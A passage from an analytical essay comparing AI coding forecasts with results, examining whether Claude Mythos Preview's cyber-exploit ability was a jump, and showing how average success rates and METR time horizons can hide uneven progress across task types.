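The higher forecast was fairly close, at about 6 points too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was about the best score at the turn of the year. The lower forecast was much too low. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent that only runs shell commands. The gap between simple and elaborate agents had shrunk from 29 points to about 7, although the simple agent wasn't the same in both comparisons. Pimpale and colleagues had effectively assumed that models would still need a lot of help from the software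 around them.

They also expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% by September 2026, so agents passed 90% within that range. But a range of almost two years would have been little help to anyone planning for a particular date. Their formula also assumed that a perfect score was possible, although some of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

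*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, was more optimistic about the same benchmark. Aaron Staley pointed out in the comments on tdo's post that the scenario forecast a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%.

Other forecasts were too cautious. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists four models from 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than METR's seven-month doubling trend implied. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, around December 2026. A model had come close to the maximum score by April 2026, at the early end of their 95% range.

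The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His review covers revenue, mathematics and other measures of progress, so its conclusion isn't specific to coding. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasts were too high and others too low.

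All these coding forecasts concern average scores on tests where earlier agents already had some success. They show that progress on such tests was roughly predictable over a year. None of them predicted when agents would first manage a type of task that every earlier system had failed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software first. The announcement is the best-known recent claim that a programming-related ability jumped from one release to the next.

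The evidence for a jump is much stronger for exploiting software flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit flaws, into a single index. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5). The ranges overlap, so the size of the difference between the two models is uncertain, though Epoch AI judges Mythos Preview to be much better at exploiting flaws.

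Earlier models could already exploit some flaws, so the index as a whole didn't rise from near zero. The results for the most serious kind of exploit look more like a jump. In Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely produce one, while Mythos Preview often did. But an early version of Mythos Preview, saved during development, was only about as good as GPT-5.5. The model therefore passed through intermediate levels before the April version, and people who saw only the released models missed them.

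GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, so the gap between them became visible only on harder ones.

Modest gains in reliability at each step, which compound over a long task, may explain part of the leap. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on separate challenges but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Compounding gains would produce that pattern, but so would better planning, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish from overall scores.

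The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Compared with the 2025 baseline, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people find more flaws when they search more, even with the same model. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main gains were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

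Size may have contributed to the leap. The blog post *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fits the earlier trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to make models larger. On this view, the break in the trend came from the return to larger models. Without the parameter counts, outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from size.

A related dispute concerns the general ability of Anthropic's models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR graph of these models and found that a jump at Mythos matched the data well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast afterwards. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation. The graph doesn't name all the models, so dprkay had to guess which one was Mythos. A line that can both jump and change slope will fit a small number of points more closely than a straight line, even if nothing changed.

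*5 Takes on Mythos* describes the case as a dangerous "threshold effect". This is easiest to defend as a claim about consequences. An attack needs a working exploit, so ability can rise gradually with little practical effect until exploits become reliable enough to use. Defenders would then face a sudden change, even if a fine enough measurement would have shown steady progress beforehand.

### Uneven progress within an average

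OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's research agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The overall figure doesn't show how widely success varied by type of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the inference work as complex coding tasks.

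The overall doubling doesn't show how any one type of task improved. As with average scores on HumanEval, a steady rise could consist of sudden jumps on different types of task at different times.

Researchers may also change which tasks they give agents. Suppose they assign only monitoring tasks, where agents always succeed 79% of the time, and inference tasks, where they always succeed 25% of the time. If the share of monitoring tasks grows from 40% to 60%, overall success rises from 47% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is plausible because people learn which tasks their agents do well, and it could make progress look faster or smoother than it was.

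Models lag further behind on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The lack of useful designs doesn't show how close the models are to success, much as scores of zero on contest problems didn't show this for small code models.

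Time horizons measured on well-specified tasks may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary work. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would complete about 86% of three-hour tasks, nearly twice the success rate OpenAI estimates for its own two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% reliability and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the extrapolated horizons are estimates from a general capability index and company tasks depend on context that METR deliberately leaves out. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied, which suggests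 that the trend on benchmark tasks may not hold for a company's own work.
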